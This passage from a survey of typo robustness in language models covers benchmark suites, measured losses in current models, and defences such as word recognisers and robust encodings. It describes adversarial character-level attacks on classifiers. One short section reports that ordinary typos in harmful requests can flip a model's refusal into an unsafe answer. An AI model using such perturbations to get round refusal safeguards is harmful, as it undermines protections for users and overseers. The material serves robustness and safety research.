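An invariance test needs no correct labels, so researchers can run it on any collection of real messages. But a model passes even if it gives the same wrong answer to both versions of a message. Directional tests cover part of this gap because they can catch a model that ignores changes of meaning. For example, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in one of two duplicate questions should make the model stop calling them duplicates.

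Ribeiro and colleagues state that CheckList can't be used directly for worst-case security issues, so its failure rates apply to accidental slips, not persistent attackers. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) still cites CheckList as evidence that models with accuracy above 90% often lack basic abilities.

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers a much larger set of changes, 20 for any task and 60 for particular tasks. Several produce misspellings, by using common human errors ("difinately"), making random edits ("Irland"), swapping letters for neighbouring keys ("worf"), or imitating the errors of software that reads scanned pages ("l1ke"). TextFlint also includes the 16 attacks from TextAttack, so it can both make random changes and search for harmful ones.

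For TextFlint, Gui and colleagues had three people rate samples of each kind of change from 1 to 5 for grammar and plausibility, instead of setting one limit on the size of changes. Plausible text had to seem reasonable and written by a native speaker. On restaurant reviews, random typos lowered the grammar score from 3.89 to 3.17 but plausibility only from 4.11 to 4.07. The raters apparently saw the errors and still thought a person could have written the text. TextFlint uses the ratings to indicate how much confidence a result deserves, and its optional filters can also discard texts by edit distance, perplexity or similarity.

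The benchmark also tested ten models that find names in news text. Their average score was 91.8 out of 100 on the original text and 82.7 when names were misspelled, as in "Shenghai" for "Shanghai". Replacing short names with longer forms, without misspelling them, lowered the average to 65.1, so typos were a weakness but not the largest.

### Later suites

After 2021, some benchmarks began to separate purposes that earlier ones had mixed. Advbench (2022) includes only tasks that someone has a reason to attack, and RobTest (2023) reports average and worst-case scores side by side. PromptBench (2023) applies typo attacks, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug, to the instructions given to a chatbot, so one misspelled instruction can affect every question in a test.

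A 2024 contest on attacking misinformation detectors rewarded small changes but set no limit on their size. As *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) explains, an attack had to change the classifier's answer while keeping the text as similar to the original as possible, and its final score was an average over all the texts. An obvious typo was allowed, but heavy misspelling lowered the score.

Language coverage has been another gap. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) notes that the main libraries support English and Chinese, and presents a system in which people help build adversarial tests for Tibetan. MulTypo (2025), the error generator mentioned earlier, also covers several languages.

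The typo tests of 2025 and 2026 described so far mostly report average losses, and RobTest's published results are for RoBERTa, a model from 2019.

| Suite | Year | Size limit | Human check | Typos included | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | 2020 | Differs by attack | None built in | Yes | Worst case |
| OpenAttack | 2020 | Differs by attack | None built in | Yes | Worst case |
| CheckList | 2020 | One swap per text | None for typos | Yes | Average |
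| Zéroe | 2020 | None; three levels, up to 80% of words | None | Yes, with other character changes | Average |
| TextFlint | 2021 | None fixed; optional filters | Ratings of a sample of each change | Yes | Average, or worst case with its attacks |
| Adversarial GLUE | 2021 | 15% of words for word attacks | Five annotators per text for most automatic attacks | Yes, 19% of the test | Accuracy on a fixed set, mostly texts that fooled earlier models |
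| Advbench | 2022 | No common limit | Ratings of a sample, two tasks | Yes | Worst case |
| RobTest | 2023 | Several sizes, with small changes counting most | Ratings of a sample of each change and size | Yes | Both |

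## What typing errors do to current language models

One argument for testing with visible misspellings is that ordinary users make them and get worse answers as a result. Much of the evidence described so far comes from systems that few people would use today, such as the translators of 2017 and RoBERTa. Several teams tested newer models in 2025 and 2026 and found that typos lowered performance on most tasks, by anywhere from under one percentage point to more than 25.

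The range is partly due to some tests containing far more typos than others. The typing records described earlier suggest errors in roughly 3% to 16% of five-letter words, so hurried typing could plausibly produce errors in one word in ten, but not in four or seven. Tests with these higher rates can still show how a model fails.

### Typos built from keyboard layouts

MulTypo, the typo generator from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, covers twelve languages in ten scripts, using the keyboard layout of each language. It adds typos one at a time:

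1. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because longer words attract more typos. A nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to be picked as a four-letter word.
2. It picks a position in the word, favouring later letters.
3. It replaces the letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops a letter or swaps two neighbouring letters. It only swaps letters that a touch typist would type with different hands, since these swaps often happen when the hands get out of step.
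4. It halves the word's chance of being picked again and starts over, until the number of typos reaches a chosen share of the number of words.

MulTypo leaves numbers alone, whether they are digits or words such as "three", because changing a number could change the correct answer.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in a set of sentences looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences, but only 4.8 of 15 sentences in which a program had made the same four kinds of error without regard to the keyboard. MulTypo did better than that program in every language except Arabic. People still rejected a third of MulTypo's English sentences on average, perhaps because most of the sentences had a typo rate of 40% or 70%.

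### Losses by task, size and training

The researchers used MulTypo to test 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, with about 1 to 13 billion parameters. The models came from Google's Gemma family, Alibaba's Qwen family and the OLMo family, which was trained mainly on English. Half were base models, which have only learned to continue a text, and the other half were the same models after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. The researchers put typos in the questions but not in the task instructions.

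The losses depended heavily on the task. At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models were about as good as before at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but their reading comprehension score fell from over 50 to about 45. Mathematics was among the most sensitive tasks, and at a typo rate of 70% Qwen's score fell from about 40 to about 27. Part of the difference may be that a passage often repeats information, while a mathematics problem usually gives each fact once and the model needs all of them.

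The table shows how much of their average score the instruction-tuned models lost at a typo rate of 10%, across all tasks and languages.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

These figures are shares of the original score, so the largest Gemma model lost only about two points. Larger models lost less in the Gemma and OLMo families, but not in Qwen. *LANTERN* (2026), another test of open models, found no clear link between size and robustness to typos, and some small models scored slightly higher on altered text than on clean text.

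High accuracy on clean text does not reliably predict how well a model handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 open models identify what a user wants from a short request. Typos did more harm than removing punctuation, writing everything in lower case or swapping neighbouring words. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times the 1.3 points lost by its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Among the other models with reasonable accuracy, the losses ranged from 6.9 to 26 points. The study used only one random set of typos on 500 requests, so the exact ranking may change with a different sample.

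Instruction tuning raised scores on both clean and misspelled text in the MulTypo tests, but it did not make the models more robust. The instruction-tuned Gemma models' mathematics score fell from about 48 to 33 at a typo rate of 40%. Instruction-tuned models often lost at least as many points as the base models, although a model with a higher score also has more points to lose. Showing the models more worked examples before the question did not narrow the gap between scores on clean and misspelled text.

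The researchers conclude that models cope best with typos in English and other widely used languages written in the Latin alphabet. Their results broadly fit this conclusion, with some exceptions. At a typo rate of 10%, Gemma's average score rose by 2% in English but fell by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali. Qwen's score, however, fell by 5.6% in English, more than in French, German, Russian or Arabic.

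MulTypo cannot imitate typing in Chinese. People usually type the sound of a Chinese word and choose the characters from a list, so they can pick the wrong ones without pressing a wrong key. Japanese raises a similar problem, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) tests errors from the software people use to enter Japanese text.

### The choice of generator

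The researchers also gave one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters three kinds of typo: MulTypo's, random edits, and errors that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues had collected from Wikipedia's edit history. These are its scores on the mathematics problems:

| Typo rate | Random edits | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

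At a 10% error rate, the Wikipedia errors and MulTypo's typos had almost the same effect, which supports using MulTypo as a stand-in for human errors at ordinary rates. At 70%, the model scored more than twice as high with MulTypo's typos as with the Wikipedia errors. The researchers write that MulTypo's effects generally fall between those of the other two methods, but at the higher rates MulTypo did the least damage on nearly all the tasks.

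MulTypo's treatment of numbers may explain part of the gap in mathematics. Its typo rate may also contribute, because it counts typos rather than damaged words. MulTypo can pick the same word twice, so a rate of 70% leaves more than 30% of the words intact. The Wikipedia collection also contains some edits that replace one correctly spelled word with another, which changes more than the spelling.

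### Errors in the instructions

Someone asking a chatbot to translate a document may paste in a clean text but mistype the request. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* by adding errors to the English instructions and leaving the source text unchanged. They used four instructions from a 2024 translation competition, 500 passages for each of three language pairs (Czech to Ukrainian, German to English and English to Chinese), and six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

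The researchers imitated seven kinds of flawed writing, each at several strengths. For each kind, they calculated the correlation between translation quality and the flawed instruction's similarity to the original. A value near 1 means quality falls steadily as the instruction becomes less similar to the original, and a value near 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Correlation |
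|---|---|---|
| Random letters | (no human pattern) | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | "Tranzlate thees" | 0.75 |
| Lazy user: casual wording and misspellings | | 0.65 |
| Common misspellings and typos | "Trranslate ti" | 0.49 |
| Learner of English: simple phrasing and misspellings | | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | "version of this pls" | 0.44 |
| Simple phrasing | "Make this text in" | 0.18 |

Spelling errors did more harm than clumsy phrasing, and random letters did the most. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic errors better because their training data contained similar ones. The correlations measure how consistently quality fell, not how far. They also depend on how much each kind of flaw affects the similarity score, and the effect of a typo on that score varies widely between sentence encoders.

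In the output samples the researchers read, most models' translations stayed much the same as the instructions got worse. Scores fell mainly because the models stopped following the rest of the instruction and added comments, repeated the source sentence or answered in the wrong language. A person could often ignore an extra sentence such as "here is your translation", but a program that expects only the translation might not. GPT-4o-mini was an exception. It added little extra text, and its lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

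The models could translate even when the instruction was gibberish. The names of the two languages and the text to be translated were still readable, which was often enough for a model to recognise the task.

The choice of instruction mattered more than most of the errors. An effective instruction with a few typos could outperform a weaker one with none, and the best instruction for one model could be the worst for another. Errors generally did less harm to short instructions. For "Translate this from German to English", realistic misspellings had no measurable relation to quality (a correlation of −0.01). For an instruction divided into sections with headings, the correlation was 0.71.

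This is good news for users who worry about their spelling, but it applies only to errors in the request, not to errors in the text being translated, which contains information that the model cannot guess from the task.

### Typos in second-language English

Many people who write to chatbots in English are not native speakers, and they also make typing errors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the two together in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos on LLM Performance*. A program rewrote standard English questions as beginners with eight different first languages might write them, and MulTypo then added typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

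The table shows the loss in percentage points on multiple-choice exam questions. The figures for beginners' English are averages over the eight first languages, calculated from the paper's scores, and the typo rate is 70%.

| Model | Beginners' English | Typos | Both | Sum of the separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 19.7 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 21.0 | 22.7 |
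| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 6.6 | 18.3 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.7 | 19.1 | 27.0 | 39.8 |

For every model, typos and a beginner's phrasing together lowered scores more than either did alone, but by less than the sum of the two separate losses. This is because some of the typos fall on questions the model already gets wrong because of the beginner's phrasing. The pattern is clearest for Llama-3-8B. The paper's text also describes a large gap between the sum and the combined loss for GPT-5.2, but its table of scores shows a gap of only half a point. On school mathematics problems, the combined loss was on average almost exactly the sum.

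The pattern was less regular in open-ended conversation, where GPT-4o graded the replies. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, grammar errors and typos together lowered scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. So a developer can't predict how well a model will answer a beginner's hasty message by testing grammar errors and typos separately.

On the exam questions, GPT-5.2's score fell three times as much with beginners' English as with very heavy typos. At a typo rate of 10%, its score fell only 0.8 points, from 85.7% to 84.9%. Liu and colleagues relied on the rewriting program to preserve the meaning, and a beginner's version of a difficult exam question may lose details that affect the answer. The typo results are less open to this objection because typos leave the wording and numbers in place.

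Typos did far more damage in a test of whether models follow exact instructions, which a program can check by rule:

| Model | Standard English | Beginners' English | Typos (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 64.3% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 50.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.0% | 50.2% | 37.7% |

This fits the finding that misspelled translation requests mainly weaken instruction-following. It may also overstate the weakness, because a typo can change an exact instruction. If the typo is in a word that the instruction requires in the reply, it is unclear which spelling a correct reply should use.

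### Patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect medical advice, such as adding typos, extra spaces or capital letters, changing the patient's gender, and making the language more emotional. They tested GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and a medical model on 61 cancer cases and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. For each message, they recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

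The researchers allowed for chance by comparing each change with the variation between repeated answers to the unaltered message. Typos changed the advice about managing at home 7.0 percentage points more often than repetition alone, the advice about seeing a clinician 3.1 points more often, and the advice about tests 0.9 points more often.

Most of these changes did not leave patients with too little care. Judged against clinicians' answers, typos increased the rate at which models wrongly told patients to manage at home by 1.8 percentage points. They increased the rate at which models wrongly left out a visit to a clinician by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Emotional language increased wrong advice to manage at home by 5.9 points. Typos made the models' advice less stable, but not consistently more or less cautious.

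The researchers also tested diagnosis, using 1,333 cases in four formats, some of which were conversations with a simulated patient. Typos reduced accuracy by 6.5% to 7.5%, depending on the format. But every other change, including capital letters and changing the patient's gender, had a similar effect, so these losses seem to reflect a general sensitivity to altered input rather than a particular problem with spelling. A program generated the typos, and another language model extracted the advice from the replies, so the figures are approximate.

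Two related studies compared models with doctors, which is a useful way to check whether a change is irrelevant. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the doctors on unaltered cases, at 91.7% against 90.5%. On cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation before and after a change, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points after the change, while the doctors' rose by 0.8. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found models more sensitive than clinicians to gender and style, but the clinicians' decisions, rather than the models', shifted when a language model had summarised the case. Neither study tested typos, so it is unclear how much misspelled messages would affect a doctor's advice.

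### Requests that a model should refuse

Typing errors can also change whether a model answers at all. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and researchers usually test this by deliberately trying to get around the refusal. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) instead tested several open models on harmful requests with changes an ordinary user might make, such as typos and rewording.

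In the models tested, small changes such as typos could turn a refusal into an unsafe answer, or an unsafe answer into a refusal. A test that uses only correctly spelled requests could therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in use.

### The strongest models tested

Most of these results come from small open models, so it is unclear whether the systems most people use have the same weakness. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in any of these studies. In 10% of the words, they either replaced one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard or swapped it with the next letter. The scores are averages over four tasks: reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning, choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and school mathematics.

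| Model | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

These are large losses for an ordinary number of typos. GPT-5.4 lost slightly more than the older GPT-4o to neighbouring-key errors. Its losses were larger when it reasoned at length before answering, which is surprising, but these models were tested on only 100 questions per task, so chance may account for some of the difference.

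Part of the loss may come from typos that changed a question's correct answer. Unlike MulTypo, this test allowed typos in numbers. Among mathematics problems that four smaller models had first answered correctly, swapped letters or digits led to a wrong answer 77% of the time if they affected a number and 33% of the time if they did not. If a typo turns 48 apples into 84, a model that calculates with 84 has read the question correctly, but the test counts its answer as wrong. The test would also penalise careful reasoning in this way, which may help explain the poor result with extended reasoning.

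The 33% for other words is still high, so numbers can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues also used problems to which other researchers had added irrelevant sentences. Damaging the relevant part of the problem lowered the four models' accuracy by 21.0 points, while damaging an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered it by only 2.5. Adding "um" and "you know" to the questions had almost no effect. A typo seems to do the most harm when it obscures something the model needs and cannot recover from the rest of the text.

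In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Typos lowered its score on exam questions by about 2%. The researchers used a language model to check whether every kind of change preserved the meaning, and three experts to check the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the changed text kept all the crucial information. Across six sets of questions, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss from typos, deleted words and extra spaces only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

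Romanou and colleagues also report losses of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, about the same as for the open models. But these figures are for the most harmful of several changes to words, such as splitting them, merging them and deleting common ones, so they are an upper limit on the average loss from typos. GPT-5 was also running with minimal reasoning.

The results for the stronger models differ. At a typo rate of 10%, GPT-5.2 lost 0.8 points on exam questions with MulTypo's typos, while GPT-5.4 lost 5 to 9 points on different tasks with a simpler generator that also altered numbers. Because both the tasks and the typos changed, these results don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

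None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or another model of its generation. Its robustness can't be inferred from the tests on small models, because larger models were more robust in some families but not in others. Programs generated nearly all of the typos, and the one comparison here that used errors collected from people involved a model with 4 billion parameters. It is therefore still unknown whether an ordinary person's typing errors noticeably affect the answers of the leading models of late 2026. To find out, researchers could collect messages as people typed them, correct only the errors, and give both versions to the same model many times.

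## Whether protection against one kind of change covers the other

The dispute over visible typos would matter less if a defence against one kind of change also worked against the others, because developers could then train a model on whichever errors were easiest to generate. Researchers have tested this by protecting a model against one kind of change and exposing it to another. Many of the tests used BERT or older translation systems, so their scores are out of date, but the results still show how each defence works and what its limits are.

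### Recovering the words first

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a program in front of a classifier to work out which words the writer meant. They first measured how much typos hurt the classifier without this program. Their attack could swap two letters, drop one, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It did not change short words or the first or last letter of any word, and it tried every permitted typo in a film-review sentence until the classifier made a mistake.

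BERT classified 90.3% of the unaltered sentences correctly. One chosen typo per sentence cut this to 45.8%, and two cut it to 24.6%. Human readers still recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

Training BERT on random typos did not protect it from typos chosen to fool it. After one chosen typo, its accuracy was 41.0%, slightly lower than without this training. Training on typos that had fooled the model raised accuracy only to 47.0%. Pruthi and colleagues found that these models could not handle typos in words that were new to them.

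The word recogniser worked much better. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the letters in between, ignoring their order, then uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. "Btuler" and "butler" have the same representation, so a swap inside a word has no effect. With the best version of the recogniser, BERT scored 88.3% with or without a swap chosen by the attacker, and 75.0% when the attacker could use all four kinds of typo. The recogniser had learned from random typos too, but its task was to restore the words. Pruthi and colleagues think this taught it spelling more directly than classifying reviews taught BERT.

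### Why fewer mistakes can mean less protection

The recogniser had a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. For words outside it, Pruthi and colleagues tried leaving the word as typed, replacing it with the neutral word "a", and passing it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words. They also tested After the Deadline, an existing spelling checker. The last column of the table gives BERT's accuracy after one chosen typo.

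| Treatment of unknown words | Words restored wrongly | Sensitivity | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as typed | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |
| Use the second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| After the Deadline instead | 11.2% | not measured | 67.0% |

The second recogniser made far fewer mistakes than the rule that replaces unknown words with "a", but protected slightly less. Leaving unknown words as typed also caused slightly fewer mistakes than that rule, but protected BERT much less.

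Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{u(s)}{n}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of typos the researchers try in one word of a sentence $s$, $u(s)$ is the number of different inputs the classifier receives from those typos, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over sentences. If 100 typos lead to 11 different inputs, the sensitivity is 11%. Each different input gives an attacker another chance to find one that the classifier gets wrong. Replacing every unknown word with "a" loses information, but it leaves the attacker few options.

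The same reasoning explains why BERT was more fragile than an older classifier that looked up whole words in a list. The older classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 58.6%, because it treated most misspellings of a word alike, while BERT received different tokens for each. Someone who makes accidental typos is probably better off with the recogniser that restores the most words, though another may work better against an attacker.

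Both kinds of user lose a little accuracy when the text has no typos. Replacing unknown words with "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered film reviews by 2 points. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser altered some correctly spelled names.

### A guarantee for a fixed set of typos

Pruthi and colleagues' attack changed one or two words per sentence. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, allowed one typo in every word. For each word $x_i$, they defined a set $B(x_i)$ containing the word itself and everything an attacker could turn it into by inserting, deleting or replacing one letter or swapping two neighbours, without changing the first or last letter. For a sentence of $L$ words, the attacker can choose any combination:

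$$B(x) = B(x_1) \times B(x_2) \times \cdots \times B(x_L)$$

"The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions, and the film-review sentences have about $10^{97}$ on average. Nobody could test them all one by one, so Jones and colleagues made most of them identical before they reached the classifier:

1. They sorted 100,000 common words into groups, tending to put words together if they could turn into the same typo. "Drug" and "dung", for example, can both become "durg".
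2. They gave each group a code, which is simply its most common word.
3. They gave each typo the code of the most common word it could have come from, and gave strings that matched no known word a single "unknown" code.
4. They trained BERT on ordinary sentences converted into codes.

The size of the groups involves a compromise. If "drug" and "dung" share a code, "durg" causes no confusion, but BERT can no longer tell the two words apart. If every word has its own code, BERT keeps all the information, but a typo can change the code. Jones and colleagues chose the groups to maximise

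$$\Phi = \gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$$

Fidelity (Fid) falls when several common words share a code, and stability (Stab) falls when typos of the same common word can get different codes. The weight $\gamma$ was 0.3, the value that gave the highest worst-case accuracy on a separate set of film reviews.

For 66% of film-review sentences, every permitted typo led to the same sequence of codes. For the others there were usually only a few sequences, and the program could run BERT on each one. It therefore found the exact worst-case accuracy within the permitted set, whereas a search for harmful typos can only give an upper limit. These are averages over six classification tasks:

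| System | No typos | Worst typos | How the researchers found the worst typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | Limited search |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | Limited search |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | Limited search |
| BERT with codes | 76.1% | 71.3% | Checked every permitted typo |

The guarantee lowered accuracy on text without typos by 10.1 points. On film reviews, BERT with codes scored 83.1% on unaltered sentences. In the Adv-BERT test described earlier, ordinary BERT scored 86.1% on film reviews even after a program had put a typo in a random word. The two tests were not identical, but the comparison suggests that unprotected BERT would work better for people who only mistype now and then. The codes are worth the lost accuracy when someone is searching for typos that make the model fail.

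Like the guarantees based on edit distance, this one covers some edits that change the meaning, such as changing "a moving film" to "a moping film".

### Typos outside the set

In the drug example, "durg" is a permitted typo but "saef" is not, because the swap moves the last letter of "safe". The permitted set also excludes "cl0sed", a missing space, and two typos in one word, so Jones and colleagues' guarantee covers none of these changes.

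Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested how much this matters, using their Charmer attack on film reviews. They started with five rules like those in the two earlier studies, then dropped one rule at a time. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Rule dropped | Against the word recogniser | Against the codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| Leave words under four letters alone | 74.6% | 0.96% |
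| Change each word only once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Keep the last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Keep the first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Use only lower-case English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

With all the rules in place, the codes stopped almost every attack, as the guarantee predicts. Allowing other characters, such as spaces, made the attack succeed almost every time.

The rules were introduced because readers find words with altered first letters hardest to read. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that an attacker can garble one word if the review as a whole remains clear. Without the rules, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits per review to defeat the recogniser, so most of the altered reviews were probably still easy to understand. Ordinary typists also leave out spaces and mistype last letters, although an accidental error is much less likely to be harmful.

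A guarantee can cover a wider set of changes. Huang and colleagues' method can count edits by character instead of by word, and could then cover a missing space. The guarantee would still hold only up to a fixed number of edits.

### From typos to synonyms and back

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained BERT against one kind of attack and tested it against another. They used Charmer, limited to one edit, for typos. For word replacements, they trained with TextGrad and tested with TextFooler. The last two columns give the attack success rates.

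| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | One chosen typo | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Against typos | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Against word replacements | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training against typos gave strong protection against typos, and training against word replacements gave some protection against synonyms, but neither protected against the other kind of change. The paper concludes that training against word replacements made typos more harmful, but the difference of 3.3 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. Typo training worked far better here than in Pruthi and colleagues' study, although both studies kept generating new attacks as the model changed. The reason is unclear because the studies used different training methods and permitted different typos.

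In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether unrealistic attacks, which take little compute, could be used to protect a model against realistic ones. They treated DeepWordBug's typos as unrealistic and synonym attacks as realistic, partly because the proofreading program LanguageTool filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug texts but only 7.3% of those from TextFooler, a synonym attack.

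Those labels are doubtful. The LanguageTool test measures how easily a program can catch a change, not whether a person would have written it. In the 2023 study of readers described earlier, three of the same researchers found that people suspected a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts. The experiment is still a useful test of whether training on typos protects against synonyms.

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained on altered texts and then attacked with TextFooler and PWWS. Each cell gives the model's accuracy under TextFooler, then under PWWS.

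| Texts | Ordinary training | Trained on typos | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5%, 12.2% | 9.3%, 19.6% | 17.7%, 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6%, 18.5% | 19.2%, 28.0% | 43.2%, 45.0% |
| News topics | 16.1%, 32.4% | 17.3%, 39.9% | 26.1%, 45.7% |

Training on typos helped a little in every case. It brought 36% to 56% of the gain from training on synonyms against PWWS, but only 12% to 31% against TextFooler. Generating up to four times as many typos did not close the gap. In the classifier's internal representations, texts with typos were clustered in a few areas, while texts with synonyms were more spread out. The researchers concluded that typos miss many of the classifier's weak spots.

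Some of the benefit of synonym training may not be real. TextFooler often changes what a text means, so a model trained on its output with the original labels may partly be learning to ignore real changes of meaning. The study also tested only whether protection against typos carries over to synonyms, not the reverse.

*SemRoDe* (2024) found some protection in the other direction. Its method trains a model on word replacements alone, teaching it to represent altered texts more like ordinary ones, and the model also became more robust to inserted characters. This finding comes from an initial test and conflicts with Abad Rocamora and colleagues' result, so whether protection carries over may depend on the training method.

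Protection against one kind of typo does not always carry over to another. In the Zéroe benchmark, RoBERTa gained less from training on other spelling changes than from training on the kind it was tested on.

Spelling and grammar checkers are effective against character changes but not against word replacements, according to *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025). A word replacement that produces "The soup was chilly", for example, leaves no error for them to find.

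### From random errors to real ones

Random typos are easy to generate, so it would be convenient if training on them prepared a model for the errors people make. Belinkov and Bisk's 2017 study found that it did little. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got better results with a different mixture of errors. In their training text, 60% of the words were clean, and 10% each had a deletion, an insertion, a substitution or a swap. They tested the systems on recorded human errors, mostly from Wikipedia's edit history. These are the BLEU scores for translation into English:

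| Language | Words misspelled | Ordinary training | Training with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.6 | 26.5 |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.6 | 18.9 |

At the heaviest level of misspelling, training with random errors recovered half of the lost quality in German, 28% in French and about 20% in Czech. At the lowest levels, it gained 0.2 points in German and 1.2 in French, and lost 0.1 in Czech. A few misspellings did little harm, so there was little to recover.

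Deletions were the most useful part of the mixture. Leaving them out lowered the German score at the heaviest level from 23.3 to 15.0, while leaving out swaps lowered it only to 23.1. Belinkov and Bisk trained on swaps and substitutions but not on deletions or insertions. This probably explains much of the disagreement, since missing letters were common among the German errors they examined.

The method did not help with posts from Reddit. The score went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French, and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that misspellings are fairly rare in these posts, and that new words, names, unusual grammar and emoticons are greater difficulties. Many of the unusual spellings are shortened forms, such as "catho" for *catholique*, which are much further from the standard spelling than typos are.

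*Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* found a clearer benefit on real text. The researchers used the error generator described earlier to add imitated errors to the training data of a Czech-to-English translator. They then tested the translator on 2,223 sentences that people had typed into a translation website, and on hand-corrected versions of those sentences.

| System | Sentences as typed | Corrected by hand |
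|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Training with imitated errors | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Automatic correction, then ordinary system | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Errors lowered the ordinary system's score by 7.6 points. Training with imitated errors recovered about half of that loss, and automatic correction recovered about a tenth. These sentences clearly contained more errors of the kind seen in training than the Reddit posts did.

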